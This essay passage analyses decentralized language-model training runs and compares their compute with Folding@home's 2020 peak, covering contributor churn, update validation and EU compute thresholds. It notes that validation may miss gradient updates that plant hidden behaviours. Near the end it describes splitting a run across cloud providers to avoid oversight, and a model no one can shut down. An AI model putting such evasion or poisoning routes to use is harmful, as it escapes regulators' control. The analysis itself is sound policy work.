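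Consilience 40B did much worse. The company Nous Research used more than three times as much computation to train it as Meta used for LLaMA-2-7B, but it also scored lower than Meta's model on all seven benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, it got 24.2%, no better than guessing. The training data also differed, so the training method may not be the cause. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the run as proof that training at this size works over internet connections, and announces a move "from provability to performance".

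Covenant-72B is the best evidence that decentralized pretraining can produce a good model. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model that took about 1.8 times as much computation to train. LLaMA-2-70B was ahead on five of the seven benchmarks, usually by less than four points. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison loose. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thinks people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

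Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but Macrocosmos stopped training it after about two days because of the cost. It had processed only a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B, so the run tested the system but did not produce a usable model. Cruz reports that during the training phases it ran at about 65% of the speed of the same GPUs in one data center. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan to train a trillion-parameter model on the network that had produced Covenant-72B, after the team behind that model had left.

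### How many of these were home computers?

INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Orion-100B were all trained on data-center GPUs. Training Consilience 40B required every participant to hold a copy of the 40-billion-parameter model, which an ordinary home PC can't do. These runs show that distant data-center machines can train a model together, whereas Folding@home relied largely on volunteers' home computers.

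Pluralis's two public runs come closer. The first, in 2025, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers. It compressed the gradients but still exchanged them at every step, and Avraham and colleagues write that waiting for these exchanges became the main bottleneck. For Pluralis-8B, in May and June 2026, Pluralis switched to occasional averaging in the background. Over 40 days, 330 machines from 176 operators took part, and 55% of the machines had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 gaming card.

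Even so, these machines were unusual for home computers, and may not have been home computers at all. Contributors needed at least 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and the median machine had 504 gigabytes, which is typical of a server. Another 22% had the L40S, a data-center card, and the rest had professional workstation cards.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing itself. It alone ran the first and last stages, which had 30% of the total capacity, and it kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. The capacity figures for the first and last stages match those of the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. If Pluralis used the same card in the middle stages, it provided about 56% of the total capacity.

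The network was reasonably efficient: per unit of theoretical computing capacity, it processed text at 63% of the rate of a conventional cluster training a similar model. Its loss stayed slightly above that of a centralized reference run, which Pluralis ended after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Both runs used the same compressed design, so the comparison measures the effect of scattered, unreliable machines but not any harm from the compression.

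Pluralis had more volunteers than it could use. It admitted no more than about 60 machines at a time, and never admitted any from 404 of the 612 internet addresses that sent requests to join. Adding copies of a stage makes the system faster but also makes it harder to keep the copies alike. Pluralis decided against adding machines to the last stage for this reason, even though that stage was slowing all the others. When Folding@home ran short of work for its volunteers in March 2020, by contrast, it could fix the problem by adding servers and simulations.

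### Machines that drop out

Machines fail even in data centers. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. The usual remedy is to save the model often and, when a machine fails, replace it with a spare and restart from the last saved version. This would not work with volunteers, who come and go all the time.

Avraham and colleagues counted 607 departures from Pluralis-8B. Their system sends each passage of text to whichever machines are available and skips those that don't respond. If a machine misses a round of averaging, the others go on without it, and if it misses two rounds out of three, it removes itself from the run. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. But in a smaller experiment with a one-billion-parameter model, learning slowed markedly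 when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed the averaging.

A new machine takes longer to start contributing than it would have on Folding@home. By the time it has downloaded its part of the model, the other machines have usually trained further, so it spends 400 steps catching up on their parameters and another 100 preparing its own updates before they count. At about 50 seconds per step, this takes seven hours. Someone who left a gaming PC running for an evening could have finished a short work unit for Folding@home but would have contributed almost nothing to Pluralis-8B.

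### Faulty and dishonest contributions

A false result sent to Folding@home would affect one chain of simulations, but a false gradient goes into the average and changes the model everyone is training. The organizers of the 2021 volunteer run therefore admitted only approved people and assumed their gradients were correct.

Covenant-72B was open to anyone with the hardware and paid contributors through a blockchain called Bittensor, which gave people a reason to join but also to cheat. Lidin and colleagues describe a program called Gauntlet that checks each update by measuring the model's loss on a little text before and after applying it. Each participant also has its own assigned text. If an update improves the model less on that text than on other text, the participant probably skipped the work or copied someone else's, and Gauntlet gives it a negative score. The system also scales every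 update to a typical size so no single update can dominate the average. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and Gauntlet accepted 16.9.

These checks should catch laziness and crude sabotage. They are less suited to catching an update that improves the model while also teaching it a hidden behavior, because the loss on a small sample of ordinary text would still fall. Gauntlet also tests only some participants each round, although it keeps a running ranking of all of them.

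Pluralis did most of its checking before a machine could join. A central server tested each machine, verified that it was running unmodified software and gave it a temporary pass, which the server could refuse to renew. Only Pluralis's own machines calculated the averages. These measures make cheating harder, but the company still had to run the central server, and a skilled attacker with full control of a machine may be able to deceive a software check. In June 2025, Macrocosmos invited anyone to help train a 15-billion-parameter model. According to Cruz, overload and deliberate attacks brought the system down almost immediately. The company went back to a model a tenth of that size, and a year later it ran Orion-100B entirely on GPUs it had rented.

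## How large a training run volunteers could support

Suppose developers solved all these problems, and a crowd as large as Folding@home's in 2020 trained one model together. Epoch AI estimated how much computation that would provide by taking the April 2020 total from the project's website and assuming that it lasted 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

2.43 × 10^18 FLOPS × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs

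Training OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and Meta's largest Llama 3 model (2024) took a similar amount of computation. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from about 5 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 FLOPs, before accounting for the difficulty of getting so many machines to work on one model.

### Converting the 2020 total

The 2.43 exaFLOPS figure is x86-equivalent and uses a 50-day counting window, and neither choice suits an estimate of training capacity. Training consists almost entirely of additions and multiplications, so a GPU's speed at exponentials helps little, and a machine that left the network weeks ago can't contribute. With the three-day window that Zimmerman and colleagues used, the x86-equivalent total is 1.01 exaFLOPS, or 8.7 × 10^24 FLOPs in 100 days. The native count for the same devices is 0.53 exaFLOPS, or 4.6 × 10^24 FLOPs in 100 days, which is less than a quarter of Epoch AI's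 figure.

Training never uses a chip's full theoretical speed. Gensyn's *GPT@home*, an essay by a company that is building a network for decentralized training, puts the share used at 38–43% for Llama 3.1 and 32–36% for GPT-4. Whether to reduce the total for this depends on why the native count assumes only a third of the theoretical speed of a good card from 2014. If the assumed speed is low because real programs fall short of theory, the count already includes this loss. If it is low because many volunteers had old or weak cards, the total should be reduced, and at 35% it falls to 1.6 × 10^24.

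Gensyn's comparison with GPT-4 has the same problem. The company says that OpenAI trained the model on 20,000 A100 GPUs with a peak of 6.28 exaFLOPS, about three times what Folding@home ever had. This compares the theoretical maximum of OpenAI's cluster with a cautious estimate for Folding@home. At 34% utilization, the cluster did about 2.1 exaFLOPS of useful work, slightly less than the website's total for Folding@home and four times the native total.

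### The same crowd with newer graphics cards

People now own much faster cards than in 2020, so the number of volunteers may be a better precedent than their total speed. About 280,000 GPUs took part at the peak. NVIDIA's RTX 5070, a mid-range gaming card from 2025, can do roughly 60 trillion 16-bit operations per second in the form that training normally uses. A data center might achieve 40% of the theoretical speed, and Pluralis-8B ran at 63% of the rate of a conventional cluster, which together suggest a utilization of about 25%:

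280,000 × 60 × 10^12 FLOPS × 0.25 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOPS

Over 100 days, that comes to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOPs, or 1.2 × 10^25 if the average machine is on for only a third of the day.

| Assumption | exaFLOPS | FLOPs in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Website, mid-April 2020, x86-equivalent | 2.43 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Paper, three days, x86-equivalent | 1.01 | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| Paper's devices, three days, native | 0.53 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
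| 280,000 RTX 5070 cards, always on | 4.2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 280,000 RTX 5070 cards, on a third of the time | 1.4 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The estimates in the last two rows are optimistic about memory. An RTX 5070 has 12 gigabytes of memory, and Gensyn says GPT-4 needed more than 10 terabytes during training. One copy of a model that size would fill more than 800 cards, so 280,000 cards could hold about 340 copies. Each copy would need a chain of more than 800 machines, compared with seven stages for Pluralis-8B. If each volunteer stayed for eight hours, a chain of 800 machines would lose one about every 36 seconds.

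With a delay of 50 milliseconds between machines, a passage of text would take 40 seconds to get through the 800-stage chain and another 40 to come back, even if sending the data took no time. The machines could work on other passages in the meantime, but they would have to keep the intermediate results in memory that is already full. The model would also need more layers than language models usually have, or several machines would have to share each layer, which requires constant fast communication.

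One possible solution is to divide the model into "experts", sub-networks that each handle part of the text, so that a passage needs only some of the machines. In the Pluralis Research paper *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) noted that nobody had demonstrated an early decentralized design of this kind beyond 257 million parameters.

By Epoch AI's rough extrapolation, averaging the 340 copies would also mean using about three times as much computation as a single cluster to train an equally good model. The most optimistic row in the table would then produce a model about as good as one that a data center could train with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs. Software compatibility is another problem, because most training software is written for NVIDIA GPUs, and AMD made nearly a fifth of the GPUs on the statistics page that AnandTech (2020) copied in March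 2020.

### How long the crowd would stay

All these estimates assume that the network stays at its peak for 100 days, but Folding@home's peak did not last. At the end of October 2025, its statistics page showed 12.9 native and 24.8 x86-equivalent petaFLOPS, about 1% of the total in April 2020. In *Historical TFLOPS stats*, a March 2025 thread on the project's forum, the user muziqaz recalled that people were very enthusiastic in the first month of the pandemic, but then the power bills arrived and "everyone just ran away". Another user, BobWilliams757, reported that the number of active users, defined as those who finished at least one work unit a week, had since stayed mostly between 8,000 and 12,000.

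These are volunteers' recollections, and they don't show how fast the network shrank in the summer of 2020. But a PC drawing 300 watts does use 720 kilowatt-hours in 100 days, which costs about $120 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the number of machines had halved every 30 days, the network would have done only as much work in 100 days as it would in 39 days at its peak, and the native estimate would fall to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOPs.

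Because the website uses fixed speeds, the present total falls when people leave but doesn't rise when those who stay buy faster cards, as a user named Rattledagger pointed out in an older thread, *Number of active folders going down?*. One team's records suggest how much this matters. According to *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026* (2026), the team had 1,481 active users at its peak on 19 April 2020, but its best month for points was January 2024, when it had 83. In January 2026, according to the same source, about 40 members a day were earning an average of 913 million points, slightly ahead of the record pace. Points exaggerate the improvement, since the project gives a bonus for returning work quickly, but these members clearly have far more computing power each than members did in 2020.

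Taken at face value, 12.9 petaFLOPS would supply 1.1 × 10^23 FLOPs in 100 days, about a quarter of what Covenant-72B took. At the assumed speed, 12.9 petaFLOPS corresponds to at most 7,700 GPUs. If they were all as fast as an RTX 5070 and ran at 25% utilization, they would supply about 10^24 FLOPs in the same time, roughly twice what Covenant-72B took. So the people who still run Folding@home could in principle match the largest decentralized run so far, if their machines could do that kind of work, but they could not come close to the compute used to train GPT-4.

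### Donors and paid contributors

It is unclear whether people would donate computing power to AI training as they did to Folding@home during the pandemic. Voelz and colleagues write that many Folding@home volunteers join out of scientific curiosity or because of a personal connection to a disease. Others are gamers and computer enthusiasts who enjoy the technical challenge and competing for points. The 2020 surge had another cause, according to Zimmerman and colleagues: people wanted to act at a time when they otherwise felt helpless. Training a language model might attract the enthusiasts, but it seems unlikely to create the same urgency.

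Still, people have donated computing to AI before. Gensyn gives the example of Leela Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from 2017 to 2021 by playing over ten million games against itself on volunteers' computers. The volunteers got a very strong Go program that anyone could use. Their machines could play the games separately, so the project avoided most of the difficulties of training a large language model. Pluralis-8B attracted more contributors than it could use, but they numbered in the hundreds, compared with Folding@home's million devices.

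Gensyn argues that volunteering "naturally caps" a network's size because the donors bear all the costs. Long reaches the same conclusion and proposes giving contributors a share in the model instead. They would receive credentials to use the model in proportion to the computing they supplied, and could sell them. The credentials would keep their value only if nobody could copy the whole model out of the network, because a company with a data center could run a copy more cheaply. Gensyn and Pluralis have a commercial interest in this argument, since both are building networks that reward contributors, but Folding@home's decline supports it.

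Bitcoin shows how much hardware people will run when they are paid. Its miners compete to solve puzzles that secure the currency, and the winners receive new coins. Long estimates that Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some 70 times as much electricity as 350,000 of NVIDIA's H100 data-center GPUs would draw. Epoch AI compares cost instead and finds a much smaller advantage. It values the mining network at about $30 billion, which would pay for one AI data center of about a gigawatt, enough to train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOPs.

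The two comparisons differ so much because AI hardware costs roughly 15 times as much per watt as mining hardware. Cost seems the better measure, since people would have to be persuaded to buy machines, not just to plug them in. The miners could not simply switch to AI, because their specialized chips can only mine. Miners also earn a currency they can sell immediately, whereas a share in an unfinished model is worth something only if people later want to use the model.

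A paid network could also use AI chips that already exist. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide in late 2025, and the largest data centers each held less than 2% of them. One percent of the world's stock, running for 100 days at 25% utilization, would supply about 3 × 10^26 FLOPs, more than any estimate based on Folding@home. Some of these chips must be idle at any given time, but their owners would compare the network's payments with what they could earn renting the chips out elsewhere.

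### How far behind the frontier

Epoch AI is optimistic about the technology but doubtful about the supply of computers. It calculated that the largest decentralized training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while the largest runs of any kind had recently grown about fivefold a year. In December 2025, the largest runs of any kind were about a thousand times larger than the largest decentralized ones. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up around the middle of 2031.

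Epoch AI's main conclusion is that decentralized training runs will not reach the frontier this decade. Using Folding@home and Bitcoin as precedents, it estimates that these runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that their growth of twentyfold a year could therefore last another three to six years. That looks too long, because at that rate even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. The room for growth would then run out well before decentralized training caught up, which strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion.

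Growth in 2026 was much slower than the trend. Covenant-72B used about 1.7 times as much computation as Consilience 40B had in 2025, and the runs that followed it, Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B, were far smaller. Leading developers rarely publish how much computation they use, so any figure for the frontier in late 2026 is an estimate. Fivefold growth from the largest runs that Epoch AI knew of in 2025 would give about 3 × 10^27 FLOPs. Epoch AI's figure for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, 3 × 10^20 useful 8-bit operations per second, gives a similar total of 2.6 × 10^27 over 100 days. At 3 × 10^27 FLOPs, a frontier run would use about 6,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. The Atlanta site could complete Epoch AI's hypothetical Folding@home run in about 19 hours.

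Developers of decentralized training nevertheless cite Folding@home as encouragement. Gensyn opens its essay with the 2.4 exaFLOPS figure as an example of what a crowd can do. Long is less impressed by volunteers, and compares their peak, given as 1.2 exaFLOPS, with the 350 exaFLOPS of the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024. The Meta figure assumes the chips use a feature that skips zeros in the arithmetic, which is of little use in ordinary training. Without it, the chips would reach about 175 exaFLOPS, still more than 140 times Folding@home's peak. Long is optimistic about paying contributors, and expects this to bring together far more computing power than any one company has.

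In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn against translating Folding@home's FLOPS directly into AI training because the workloads are so different. They still think the project illustrates roughly how much computing a community could pool. That seems a fair use of the number, as long as readers don't mistake it for the size of a model the community could train.

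### Rules that depend on training compute

Some AI regulation uses training computation as a rough guide to which models might be dangerous. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs, and requires its provider to do more, such as assess and reduce serious risks. Epoch AI's version of the Folding@home run would use twice the threshold, and the native version would use less than half of it. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth. A decentralized run could exceed the threshold within a few years even if it stayed far behind the frontier, although it would probably produce a weaker model than a data center would with the same computation.

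The threshold applies wherever the computers are, but it is harder to enforce when they are scattered. Regulators can find a large data center and hold its owner responsible, but they may not notice thousands of separate machines or know whom to contact. So far, decentralized projects have had identifiable organizers. Pluralis, for instance, could have stopped its run by switching off its own machines. Kryś and colleagues note that no project has yet achieved full decentralization, but that several developers are aiming for it. Long uses the term "No-Off Problem" for what would follow, which is that no single party can shut down a model that exists only in pieces on many people's machines. Long nevertheless argues that such networks would reduce overall risk, because their work would be more open and more people would share control.

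Kryś and colleagues also worry that companies or criminals could, without any volunteers, divide a large run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a small job. Methods like DiLoCo make this easier because the parts of the run rarely need to communicate. In INTELLECT-1, the parts exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to hide could make the intervals longer or irregular. Someone might pay 50% more to avoid oversight, but probably not five times as much.

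Proposed responses include requiring cloud providers to verify customers' identities, watch for suspicious workloads and share information with each other. Chips could also have built-in mechanisms to help detect large training runs. These measures are at an early stage, and customer checks would not cover gaming PCs that people already own. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful because decentralized training still needs many good chips. They suggest extending the controls to memory speed and to the equipment that connects GPUs within a server.

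They recommend better estimates of how much computing power consumer GPUs could supply, and research on how society could cope if capable models became widely available. They also see benefits in decentralized training, such as giving more people a say in AI and using private data without collecting it in one place. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defenses against misuse improve in the meantime.
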